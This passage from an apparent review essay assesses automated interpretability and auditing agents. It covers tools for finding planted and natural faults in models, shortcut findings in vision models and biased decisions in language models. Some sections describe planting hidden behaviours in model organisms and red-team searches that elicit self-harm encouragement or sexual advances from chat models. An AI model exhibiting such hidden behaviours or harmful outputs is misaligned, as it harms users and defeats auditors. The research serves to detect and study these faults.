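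The same experiment shows how an agent's expectations can hinder its search. Agents with access to only the early training data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with access to all the training data did worse. They looked mainly at data from the later stages of training, seemingly because they assumed that such a fault must come from there.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on behaviours nobody had planted. They gave an agent a conversation in which a model had done something unexpected, along with a proposed change to the prompt, and asked for the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. They had already tried each change about 30 times and kept only the clear cases, where the rate of the behaviour moved by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15.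 The agent could consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

None of the three tools improved the predictions for either subject model. Replacing the main backbone, Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but the predictions still did not improve. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural language autoencoder's outputs stated a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

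Unlike in an auditing game, the agent in this task receives the behaviour and a possible cause, so a tool that suggests where to look doesn't help it. The negative result therefore doesn't rule out that white-box tools can supply hypotheses about natural faults, but it does suggest that they are poor at deciding between hypotheses and that an agent still needs experiments for that.

### How a planted behaviour differs from a natural one

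How well a tool works on a planted behaviour can depend on the training method used to plant it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as steering talk about food towards Italian dishes. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four white-box techniques still gave very different results depending on the training method.

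Two of the findings suggest that benchmarks may be too easy. Most planted behaviours come from a short extra round of training on a narrow topic. When the researchers instead built the behaviour into a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a fault would arise by accident, it was often harder to detect. Detection was usually much harder still when a model without the behaviour learned it by training on the outputs of a model that had it. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

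Narrow training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with planted decision rules and found that the training had damaged their ability to converse and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original model's. They then planted the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens, a white-box technique that translates activations into likely next words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

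Wang and colleagues also planted three shortcuts in models that answer medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment when the patient is young, and choosing a low dose when the patient is Asian. An investigator agent's success again varied with how well training had preserved the model's other abilities. These shortcuts are more realistic than a fixation on Italian food, but patient sex, age and race are among the first things an auditor would check.

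Like the shortcuts planted in vision models, all these planted behaviours had a short description from the start. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench are mostly variations on existing concerns about language models. An agent that names one of them has achieved blind recovery. A fault that nobody planted may be spread across many situations and have several causes. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their narrow training may change only a small, readable part of a model's internals.

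Like FIND, AuditBench gives credit only for planted faults, but its models also contained an unplanted one. The researchers had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for odd behaviour beyond what they had planted. It flagged 2,240 transcripts in which the subject model finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. All but five came from models trained with the stronger suppression method. The researchers traced the fault to a bug that had put users' messages in place of the model's answers in about 11 percent of the training pairs, then corrected the data and retrained the models.

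## What agents reported about unaltered vision models

MAIA and SAIA have both produced findings about unaltered vision models, but only a few. These models have no planted answer to check a finding against, so readers have to judge each finding by its experiments and its novelty by earlier published work.

### MAIA and the black labradors

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on individual ImageNet classes of the classifier ResNet-152. They asked MAIA to find settings in which the model gave the class a relatively low probability although the object was present, or in which the model clearly preferred one part of the class. They prompted MAIA to look for different types of bias and gave gender, ethnicity, context and breed as examples.

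MAIA found that the model was likely to misclassify black labradors, according to *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from the researchers' own laboratory, MIT CSAIL. The article describes this as a sign of bias towards yellow labradors. If most labradors in the training photographs are yellow, the model could be using coat colour as a shortcut.

Another possible explanation is that black labradors are harder to tell from other breeds, because ImageNet also has a class for the flat-coated retriever, which is usually black. Testing yellow dogs of other breeds could separate the two explanations. If the model treats yellow fur as a sign of a labrador, it should label some of those dogs "labrador" too.

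The error count also depends on who decides that a prediction is wrong. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, had people judge the predictions of a similar network, ResNet-101. Counting predictions as correct when at least four of five people agreed with them cut the error rate from 22.69 to 9.47 percent, so most people accepted more than half of the apparent errors. MAIA takes the correct answer from the prompt it sends to the image generator, so it may count a reasonable prediction as wrong if a picture meant to show a black labrador looks like another breed.

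MAIA reported that the classifier behaved uniformly on flagpoles. But Rott Shaham and colleagues mention that the image generator is unreliable when asked for "a flagpole without a flag". If every generated flagpole had a flag, MAIA could not have learned whether the classifier relies on the flag to recognize a flagpole.

The prompt may have made failures harder to find. It kept an instruction from MAIA's neuron tasks to update hypotheses only if activation values were higher than in previous experiments. That rule suits a search for what a neuron responds to. In a search for failures, the most informative images often have low scores, and an agent that followed the rule literally would not learn from them.

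Rott Shaham and colleagues show results of this search for some ImageNet classes and write that the experiment "surfaces only broad failure categories". On their project page, they call it a "preliminary demonstration". They expect that experiments aimed at a particular use of a model could identify more specific biases.

### SAIA on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues report more detailed evidence for five concepts, three in CLIP's image encoder and two in the object detector YOLOv8. For CLIP, they measured how closely its representation of an image matched that of a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". For YOLOv8, they used the detection score for the object.

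SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratory settings. It also concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle. The fifth concept was "wine glass" in CLIP. Li and colleagues first tested each conclusion on generated images, then used it to select real photographs that had or lacked the attribute. The average scores were these:

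| Concept | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Biker (YOLOv8) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All the differences are in the predicted direction. The real photographs are the stronger test, because SAIA developed its explanations partly on generated images. If the explanations were worthless, all five comparisons using real photographs would go in the predicted direction only one time in 32. That calculation assumes nobody chose these five concepts because their results fit the predictions, but Li and colleagues do not say how many concepts they tried or how they chose the ones they report.

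Some of CLIP's score differences on real photographs are very small, at 0.02 for teachers and 0.01 for wine glasses. The paper gives neither the number of photographs nor the spread of their scores, so it is unclear whether a difference of 0.01 is more than noise. It is also unclear whether these differences would change a decision. CLIP usually classifies an image by comparing it with several phrases and picking the closest, so a drop of 0.02 for "teacher" matters only if another phrase, such as "A picture of a student", is within 0.02 of it. Li and colleagues report scores only for the target phrase.

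The pedestrian result could be more serious. In real photographs without a crosswalk, the average detection score for pedestrians was 0.07. A driving system that ignored detections below 0.25, for example, would probably miss many of them.

However, the crosswalk may not explain the whole difference. People photographed on crosswalks may also tend to be close up and in full view, while people in other street photographs may be far away or partly hidden. In generated images, where the prompts gave more control over the scene, the difference was half as large (0.21 compared with 0.42), and pedestrians without a crosswalk still scored 0.33 on average.

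This problem is worse for bikers. The viewing angle made a difference of only 0.03 in generated images but 0.15 in real ones. The image generator may not have drawn the requested angles, or the real photographs may have differed in something besides the angle. For crosswalks, Li and colleagues could have tested the cause more directly by replacing the crosswalk in a real photograph with plain road. SAIA has an editing tool that can attempt this, but the reported check compares different photographs.

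### Known kinds, possibly new instances

Li and colleagues write that these dependences "have not been previously documented", and there is a reasonable case for calling them discoveries. SAIA was given the name of a concept and some general categories of bias, but no list of attributes for that concept. Its conclusions were specific enough to test. The developer of a driving system could use "45-degree and rear views" to decide which pictures of bikers to collect, but "viewing angle" would be too general for that.

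The kinds of dependence were already well known, though. Li and colleagues' own introduction cites earlier work on backgrounds, objects that appear together, colour and pose. One of the papers they cite, by Alcorn and colleagues (2019), is about how easily unusual poses of familiar objects fool neural networks. The prompts also mentioned most of these kinds:

| Finding | Known kind | Related hint in the agent's prompt |
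|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 misclassifies black labradors | Object colour | Breed |
| CLIP recognises teachers by classrooms | Background | Settings and environments |
| CLIP recognises scientists by traditional laboratories | Background | Settings and environments |
| YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks for pedestrians | Background | Settings and environments |
| YOLOv8 favours certain views of bikers | Pose | Angle |

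All five findings are therefore, at best, new instances of a known kind, and even their newness is uncertain. Li and colleagues state that nobody had documented the CLIP and YOLOv8 findings, but they do not describe a search for earlier reports. Rott Shaham and colleagues do not claim that the labrador finding is new.

Some of these dependences may not be shortcuts, because a photograph often shows someone's profession only through the surroundings. A classroom is relevant evidence if the task is to match photographs with captions, but it becomes a shortcut if someone uses CLIP to identify teachers wherever they are. Relying on a laboratory to recognise scientists is easier to criticise, because many scientists work outdoors or at a computer.

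The biker finding fits the definition of a failure mode better than that of a shortcut. A biker seen from behind is still a biker, so the detector may be using the right object but recognising it poorly from other angles. Car cameras probably record many bikers from behind, which could explain the preference. For a driving system, the crosswalk finding is the clearest example of an unwanted shortcut, since pedestrians also cross the road in other places.

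### What people found by looking

Before there were agents, people found similar dependences by inspecting what models had learned. In 2022, for example, Neuhaus and colleagues found that models associated bird feeders with hummingbirds. Few auditors would have put such an odd cue on a list, although objects that appear together are a familiar kind of shortcut.

Other methods give people keywords to inspect. *Say My Name* (2024) applies one such method to pictures from ImageNet and ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. For stick insects and rhinoceros beetles, the keywords included "hand", "thumb", "plants" and "foliage". The researchers looked at the pictures and found that several showed the insect in a person's hand, often among plants. They concluded that the similarity between the animals was not the only cause of the model's errors on these classes.

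The paper calls this a "possible bias", which is appropriate because keywords and photographs alone cannot show that a hand changes the model's answer. An agent could test that hypothesis by showing the model the same insect on a leaf, a table and a palm.

### Candidates from failed detections

Methods that start from data can supply hypotheses that a language model would not have guessed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine hypotheses from both sources in *GH-ESD* to find what they call error slices, groups of similar cases on which a model does badly. They apply the method to object detectors and to models that outline objects in an image.

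A language model first reads a short description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model then describes regions in a sample of images. A language model looks for recurring attributes in these descriptions, such as what hides the object from view, and turns them into further hypotheses.

However, the descriptions come only partly from the data. To keep them from varying too much, Zhang and colleagues have the vision-language model describe attributes that the language model proposes from its general knowledge. If those attributes do not include reflections, for example, the descriptions may omit reflections even if they appear in many of the failures.

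To test a hypothesis, a vision-language model answers whether each region fits it. The method turns the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", written z_yes and z_no, into a number between 0 and 1:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If night causes errors, pictures that fit "bicycle at night" more clearly should produce more of them. To test this, the method takes only regions with c above 0.5, sorts them by c and moves a window along the sorted list. In each window, it fits a straight line to the error against c. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest upward slope exceeds 0.2.

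This test can be easy to pass, depending on the width of the windows. Suppose a window contains five regions with c = 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector is right on the first two and wrong on the other three. The slope is then 30, far above the threshold, although these five results could easily arise by chance. Keeping only the steepest window makes a chance result even more likely. Zhang and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05.

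Zhang and colleagues evaluated the method on more than 12,000 images using the errors of ordinary, unaltered models. On object detection, its precision among the ten top-ranked results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. Three senior researchers had first studied the errors and defined 42 slices, 21 for detection and 21 for outlining objects. For every object outside these slices, they replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer. This made scoring cleaner but removed every failure the researchers had not named. The score therefore measures blind recovery of known failures, although those failures occurred naturally.

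### Candidates from a sparse autoencoder

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's internal representations of ImageNet photographs and uses the features it learns as candidate biases. GPT-4o then names the features for human readers, but the method does not use these names to decide which features are biases. It can therefore find an unfamiliar pattern even if no language model would have suggested it.

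For each class, the method first separates features that are essential for recognition from those that merely accompany the object. It covers the part of the image where a feature is active and measures how much CLIP's match with the class name falls. It then shows only that part and measures how much of the match remains. Suppose a picture of a sea turtle has a match of 0.25, which drops to 0.20 when the shell is covered and is 0.22 when only the shell is visible. For this picture, the two ratios are:

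necessity = 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25

sufficiency = 0.22 / 0.25 = 0.88

The method averages each ratio over the pictures in the class, then takes the mean of the two averages. Features with unusually high results count as essential, and the rest count as context. A context feature counts as a bias if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context features. Because this threshold is relative, almost every class will probably have some "biases", even those with varied photographs.

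For example, about 75 percent of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15 percent show the turtle underwater. Choi and Lim also report "previously unannotated" biases in ImageNet, including cultural biases and objects that often appear together. These particular patterns may not have been labelled before, but both types of bias are familiar. The method mainly describes the dataset, so it finds spurious correlations but doesn't show that a model relies on them as shortcuts.

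The method may also misjudge shortcuts that CLIP itself has learned. If covering the beach greatly reduces CLIP's match with "sea turtle", the method may treat the beach as essential rather than as a bias. The same could happen with classrooms and teachers if SAIA's finding is correct. Using a different model to judge what is essential would help if that model had not learned the same shortcut.

An agent could start from this kind of list and run the missing experiments. MAIA and SAIA already start from exemplars, but a summary of the whole training set could suggest a less common attribute that those few images do not show. No reported finding about an unaltered model came from combining such a list with an agent's experiments.

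### What a few findings can establish

One well-tested case can show that a model depends on a particular feature. If a detector repeatedly misses pedestrians when only the crosswalk changes, that is enough to justify collecting better data, even if the agent overlooked other failures. The evidence for YOLOv8 is close to this standard, though controlled edits to real photographs would strengthen it.

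A few successful cases cannot show how often an agent succeeds. If Li and colleagues ran SAIA on only five concepts, it produced a supported explanation every time, but if they ran it on 50 and reported the best five, its success rate could be as low as 10 percent. Even a complete list of runs would not show how many dependences the agent missed, because nobody knows how many an unaltered model has.

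A second, independent search would allow a rough estimate of how many dependences a model has. Suppose an agent finds five, human auditors find eight, and two appear on both lists. The agent has then found a quarter of the auditors' dependences. If it has also found a quarter of all the model's dependences, the total is about 20, of which the two searches together have found 11. The true total would probably be higher, because this estimate assumes that all dependences are equally easy to find, and both searches are likely to miss the unfamiliar ones.

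Part of such a comparison is already possible. Researchers could check which of the spurious ImageNet features listed by Neuhaus and colleagues affect ResNet-152, run an agent on the same classes without showing it the list, and count how many it finds. This would measure how well the agent finds shortcuts that arose naturally, and any confirmed feature not on the list could be a real discovery. Neither Rott Shaham and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a test.

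## What automated searches found in unaltered language models

Automated searches have produced many more findings about unaltered language models than about unaltered vision models. Two of the best-tested sets of findings came from fixed pipelines, which, unlike agents, don't choose new experiments in response to results. Arcuschin and colleagues built one for job, loan and university applications, and Ravuru and Srivastava built the other, UNMASK, for text classifiers. Both are still relevant to whether agents find unanticipated shortcuts, because a language model supplies the hypotheses, as the backbone model does in an agent. If that model suggests only familiar attributes, stricter testing cannot add unfamiliar ones.

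### Thirty applications per task

To get varied attributes to test without writing a list by hand, Arcuschin and colleagues sorted the applications for each task into ten groups of similar texts and took three from each group. From these samples of 30, a language model proposed 647 attributes across the three tasks. The researchers removed duplicates and attributes they could not vary cleanly, then tested the remaining 321 on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B.

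The instructions steer the language model towards these suggestions. They direct it to consider what might influence a "malicious or biased human" judging the applications, and to pay special attention to factors that should not matter, with protected attributes as the first example. The model would probably have suggested gender and race anyway, but after such a prompt, their appearance on the list is little evidence that it can come up with them on its own.

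The significant effects fall into six groups. The last column gives the percentage-point difference in approval rate between the two versions of an application.

| Attribute that raised approval | Task | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | All three | 7 | 1.5–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | All three | 6 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Minority religion | Loans | 1 | 3.7 |
| Spanish language skills | Hiring | 1 | 4.0 |
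| Good English | Loans | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal tone | Loans | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |

The three less expected attributes therefore had effects about as large as those of gender and race, but 23 of the 26 rows in the paper's three result tables concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion.

That count makes the search look more one-sided than it was, because many rows test the same attribute in different ways. For example, six of the 13 hiring rows are about gender and differ in whether the edit changes a pronoun, a first name or an explicit label. Merging all such rows leaves only the six attributes above, three of which are not demographic.

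The count also excludes influences that the researchers filtered out because the models often gave them as reasons. This filter accounts for 83 percent of the cases in which a candidate influence did not become a finding for a given model. In the other 17 percent, the influence did not reach statistical significance.

Some of the discarded effects were large. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, more than three times the largest effect in the table. The researchers did not count this as a hidden bias because 79 percent of the model's responses cited language proficiency. A model that writes more in its responses can also appear less biased than it is. Grok 4.1 Fast has no reported bias in university admissions, but the filter had removed 87 percent of its candidate biases before the main tests began.

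### How new the language findings are

Arcuschin and colleagues describe biases involving Spanish fluency, English proficiency and writing formality as previously unknown in these models. They compare their findings with earlier manual work, including a study by Karvonen and Marks that had tested the same CVs for race and gender bias. The three biases are new relative to that work, but they are best graded as new instances of a known kind, because language skill often stands in for national origin and a careful auditor of loan decisions might well think of writing style.

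The effects also seem to be specific to each task. When the researchers tested Spanish fluency in loan applications, the effect was −0.5 points and not significant. In hiring, the effect of formal writing was −1.3 points, also not significant. Repeated searches within a single task gave more consistent results. In five repeats of the loan search on Gemma 3 12B, a gender effect appeared every time, and English proficiency and formal tone each appeared four times. Minority ethnicity appeared only twice, so a single run can miss even an obvious attribute.

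The formality result has another weakness, because the paired applications can differ in more than tone. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant wants a large loan for a holiday. In the casual version, the purpose is to relax and have a great time. In the formal version, the holiday will let the applicant's family recharge and make lasting memories. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version and approved the formal one. If many pairs differ in this way, part of the effect may come from the more sympathetic purpose.

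In the test with secret instructions, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to be biased for or against each of 20 attributes, which made 40 cases. The pipeline detected 34 of these hidden biases and reported the right direction for each. The six it missed had significant effects, but the filter misclassified them as reasons the model had stated. In another 40 cases, the researchers told the model to state the bias openly, and the pipeline correctly filtered out all of them.

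This is good evidence for the later stages of the pipeline but no evidence about the first, because all 20 attributes came from the generator's suggestions. An attribute that the generator never proposes never reaches the tested stages. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding candidates from human experts or refining the list over several rounds.

### Old shortcuts and a frequent pronoun

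In UNMASK, GPT-4o writes its rules after reading small batches of training examples without their labels. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa as subject models because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use. The main experiment therefore measures blind recovery of known shortcuts. Because these shortcuts arose in ordinary training, the experiment is more realistic than a test with planted ones.

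The pipeline selected ten rules for comparing sentences. Three predict that the second sentence follows from the first when the two share many words. Six predict a contradiction from negations or absolute words such as "never". The last predicts neither relation when the second sentence is much longer than the first. Counterfactual edits confirmed nine of the rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

Word overlap and negation are the best-known shortcuts for this task. The prompt gave GPT-4o word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a rule may compute, so GPT-4o did not have to come up with word overlap unaided. The prompt did not include which label such a rule would predict or whether a model used it.

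Two of the rules confirmed for BERT look less familiar. One requires "and", "but" or "however" in the first sentence and "never" or "always" in the second. The other requires "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second. Words like "and" and "is" are so common that the first condition rules out few sentence pairs. BERT may be reacting only to the absolute word or the negation, which was already on the list.

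The toxic-comment classifiers offer a better chance of finding something undocumented. Seven of the ten rules selected for them concern identity, such as mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation. The dataset has labels for eight identities, and the rules recovered six of them without using those labels, missing only male and female. For comparison, the researchers ranked single words by how strongly they were associated with toxicity. The top ten were all insults and recovered none of the eight identities, so the language model helped find patterns that simple counting missed.

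Ravuru and Srivastava call the other three rules novel, but only in the weak sense that the dataset's identity labels don't include them. One rule detects insults, which may be what makes a comment toxic. Another detects interjections, but it did not pass the test on BERT in which an edit removed only that pattern.

The third rule, frequent use of "you", passed this stricter test and is the strongest candidate for an undocumented shortcut. When edits removed this pattern, usually along with others, BERT's estimated probability of toxicity fell by about 40 percentage points. The dependence makes sense because personal attacks address someone, but thanks and advice do too. This shortcut may not have been reported for these classifiers before, but researchers have long known that text classifiers rely on individual words.

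The study's most surprising findings came when the researchers ran the first two stages of UNMASK, without a subject model, on RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse answers for testing reward models. Much of the output was familiar, such as links between quality ratings and length, lists or refusals. But in mathematics, answers with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had about 23 times the odds of being the preferred answer. In another part of the collection, names of Harry Potter houses were associated with preferred answers, which the researchers attribute to noise from one topic.

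GPT-4o could suggest testing for Harry Potter houses because it was reading the answers, whereas general knowledge about bias is unlikely to lead anyone to that test. So far these are only spurious correlations, and they may be chance features of a small dataset. To show that they are shortcuts, someone would have to edit the phrases out and see whether a reward model's scores change.

### Preferences of model judges

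A third study relies less on a language model to choose hypotheses. Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with those of people on 27,734 pairs of answers.

The researchers first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences, which produced 32 features, each representing one way two answers can differ. GPT-5.1 described each feature from the five pairs where it was strongest, and a smaller model applied the description to 100 other pairs. For 18 features, the description matched the feature well enough to count as reliable.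 Principal component analysis, a simpler statistical method, produced only 4 such features.

For each judge, the researchers estimated how much a feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the other features and length constant. The results confirmed that model judges favour refusals more than people do. The estimated effect of fulfilling a harmful request was about six percentage points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people.

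Other differences had not been on the usual lists of judge biases, such as those for answer length and order. All three models preferred answers that emphasised concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that emphasised flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned slightly the other way. The models also had a stronger preference than people, by at least seven points, for answers that discussed emotions and empathy rather than personal growth and resilience.

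The researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.1 on questions from two Reddit forums. On legal questions, the model was less favourable than Reddit users to answers that suggested lawsuits or surveillance equipment. On academic questions, it preferred longer and more formal answers. But GPT-5.1 and the users agreed on only about 30 percent of these pairs of answers, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A mix-up in the labels would produce the same pattern as a real difference in taste, so the Reddit findings are weaker than the others until someone rules out that error.

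All these results are correlations. Wedgwood and colleagues did not test whether rewriting an answer to be more concrete changed the judge's choice, so the judges may be responding to something else that tends to accompany concreteness. The features also explain little of the judges' behavior. They predicted the judges' choices at 0.61 to 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks trained directly on those choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but few of the networks' features had a reliable description.

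The preference for concreteness is a reasonable candidate for a discovery, because nobody had to suspect it beforehand. However, the method still depends on describing each feature in words. The 14 features without a reliable description played no part in the findings, and a preference that people have no ready phrase for would probably end up among them.

### Known behaviour, unknown trigger

A chat model's output varies much more than a yes-or-no decision, so researchers may not know in advance what the model does wrong or what triggers it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) contrasts open-ended auditing with tools like its own, which measure a behaviour that a researcher has specified. Several recent searches fall between the two. A researcher names the unwanted behaviour, and the search looks for ordinary messages that produce it.

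Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has built several such searches. In early work, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained agents to find prompts that elicit a given behaviour. The lab's later work on "pathological behaviors" applied the idea to unaltered Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and required realistic prompts. Agents struggle to learn how to elicit rare behaviours because almost every attempt fails without showing them what to change. Transluce therefore trained its agents using an estimated lower bound on how often and how strongly responses match the description of the behaviour.

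In its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce says the agents found "previously unknown behaviors of concern", such as models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. This matters to anyone who deploys such a model. Encouragement of self-harm is one of the first things safety testers look for, but it was not known that harmless-looking messages could trigger it. By the grades used for shortcuts, the finding is a new instance of a known kind of failure.

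In *WeirdChat* (2026), Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues applied automated searches to six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. One method used the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generated and tested very large numbers of prompts. The catalogue has more than 1,300 patterns and over 175,000 transcripts. Many of the patterns are familiar, such as a model denying that it is an AI or claiming to have a body.

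A few failures are much harder to anticipate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a lifeboat that will sink unless someone goes overboard. A model called Inkling answered a tired user's question about cleaning grout and then made a sexual advance. The sexual advance is inappropriate behaviour, a category the researchers were searching for, although few testers would have tried a question about grout. The Russian reply fits none of the broad categories they list, such as harmful advice or misinformation, so it is the catalogue's best candidate for a failure that nobody was looking for.

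The catalogue lacks explanations. Chowdhury and colleagues say they do not yet know why the lifeboat question produces Russian. The prompt puts its text between "scenario" and "task" tags, uses bullet points and names two schools of ethics, and any of these might matter. An obvious way to find out would be to make the kind of counterfactual edits an interpretability agent makes, first removing the tags, then changing the topic, then rewriting the bullets as a paragraph. Until someone does this, the Russian reply is reproducible but cannot yet be called a shortcut or a well-described failure mode.

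The search also depended on an automated judge, Gemma 4 31B, which was one of the six subject models. An early version of the judge's instructions led it to count advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. Searches tend to exploit such errors, because a prompt whose response is wrongly flagged scores as well as one that produces the real behaviour. To correct the errors, people reviewed transcripts over several rounds, and a language model revised the instructions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

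Some patterns appear in only 1 percent of responses even to the prompt that triggers them. A tester who tried that exact prompt ten times would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The rates do not show how often users encounter a behaviour, because the searches selected prompts that produced it. Anthropic gives a similar warning about one of its own audits, which looked for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. A lower rate in another model may only mean that nobody found the right scenario for it.

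### Combinations of ordinary attributes

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of messages that cause failures, such as messages in Chinese that ask about family roles. It searches for categories rather than single prompts because users will rarely type a given prompt word for word. One model writes realistic messages for a category, the subject model answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer violates a given principle, such as not being sexist. The category's score is the average rating. Another model identifies messages that openly ask for bad behaviour, so that the search favours surprising failures.

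One version of the search is close to an agent's loop. It keeps a pool of the messages that have produced the worst answers so far. A language model reads them and describes what they have in common, and the search tests that description as its next category. It then tries messages from random categories and from categories that keep only some of the shared attributes. The results change the pool, and the cycle repeats. Unlike the generator that read 30 applications, this language model bases its hypotheses on the subject model's failures.

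The researchers tested seven models against 12 principles. Their searches found categories with worse violations than random sampling found with the same number of messages. The researchers report many categories they had not anticipated. In one example, a user asks for funny academic course names for a women's graduation party and gets sexist jokes. In another, a student asks about the future of technology and is told that AI will rule humanity.

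The second example depended on a combination of language, format and topic. A question about technological timelines was far more likely to produce such claims if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. All three are ordinary things to vary, but an auditor who varies them one at a time may see little effect. Testing every combination is also impractical, since even 20 languages, 10 formats and 500 topics would give 100,000 categories, each needing many messages.

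Rahn and colleagues suspect that this behaviour comes from how developers assemble training data, though they have not traced it to any particular data. If one batch of examples happens to combine a language, a format and a style of answer, a model may learn to use the language and format as cues for the style. Those cues would then be shortcuts, much like the beach in the bird detector.

Among the results of these searches, this is the strongest candidate for a dependence that people would not have listed. Language and formatting are well-known influences on language models, so if each attribute is graded separately, this is still a new instance of a known kind. But a list of attributes would not have led an auditor to this combination, which the search found by building on earlier results.

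### An agent without a target

Anthropic's red-teaming agent searches without being told which behaviour to look for. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* credits the agent with finding behaviours that appear in the Claude 4 system card, the safety report for those models. The paper's example is a "spiritual bliss" state. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 very often begins to express spiritual bliss if it talks to another copy of itself for enough turns.

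Here both the behaviour and its trigger were unexpected. Lists of concerns about language models include flattery, deception and dangerous advice, and it is hard to see which entry would have led a tester to this state. Of all the findings about unaltered models, this one has the strongest claim to being a new kind of behaviour. It is not a new kind of shortcut, because nobody has identified an attribute of the conversation that the model wrongly relies on. Whether it is a failure depends on what the model is for. It would be harmless in an experiment, but a nuisance if two copies were supposed to be sharing a task.

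The agent's part in the discovery is also uncertain. "Surfaced" could mean that the agent produced the first example or that it reproduced something staff had already seen in other tests. A record of when the spiritual bliss state first appeared in the agent's transcripts, and when a person first noticed it, would show which happened. Such records would be useful for other findings too, because newer models can soon learn about a reported behaviour from their training data. Any backbone model trained on discussions of the Claude 4 system card can now suggest spiritual bliss before running an experiment.

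## Whether the hypotheses come from experiments or from what the agent already knew

An agent can run sensible experiments and still get its answer from something its backbone model read in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines this problem most directly. The researchers built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, gave it six published studies to repeat, and checked how much the backbone could produce without any experiments.

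### Six published analyses

Each of the six analyses explains a circuit, a set of components in a language model that together perform one task. In the best-known task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers traced this ability in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to a group of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress attention to "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Another analysis covers the same task in a second model. The other four cover comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits have between 8 and 64 components.

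The agent received the list of components and had to explain each one. It began with example prompts and some initial results, then chose its own experiments. One of its tools was activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the model's prediction changes. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. In a one-pass system used for comparison, the same backbone model received a fixed set of results from the same tools and had to give its explanation immediately. GPT-5 then judged which of the circuit's published descriptions each explanation matched.

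Both systems came fairly close to the published accounts, and the agent did about as well as the one-pass system. The one-pass system also had experimental results, though it could not choose the experiments, so the comparison does not show that experiments are useless. The scoring is also coarse. GPT-5 chose among two to seven descriptions per circuit, so a vague explanation could match the right one, and a more detailed explanation earned nothing extra. For one name mover head, the agent tried companies and celestial bodies in place of people and concluded that the head responds only to human names, but this finding did not change its score.

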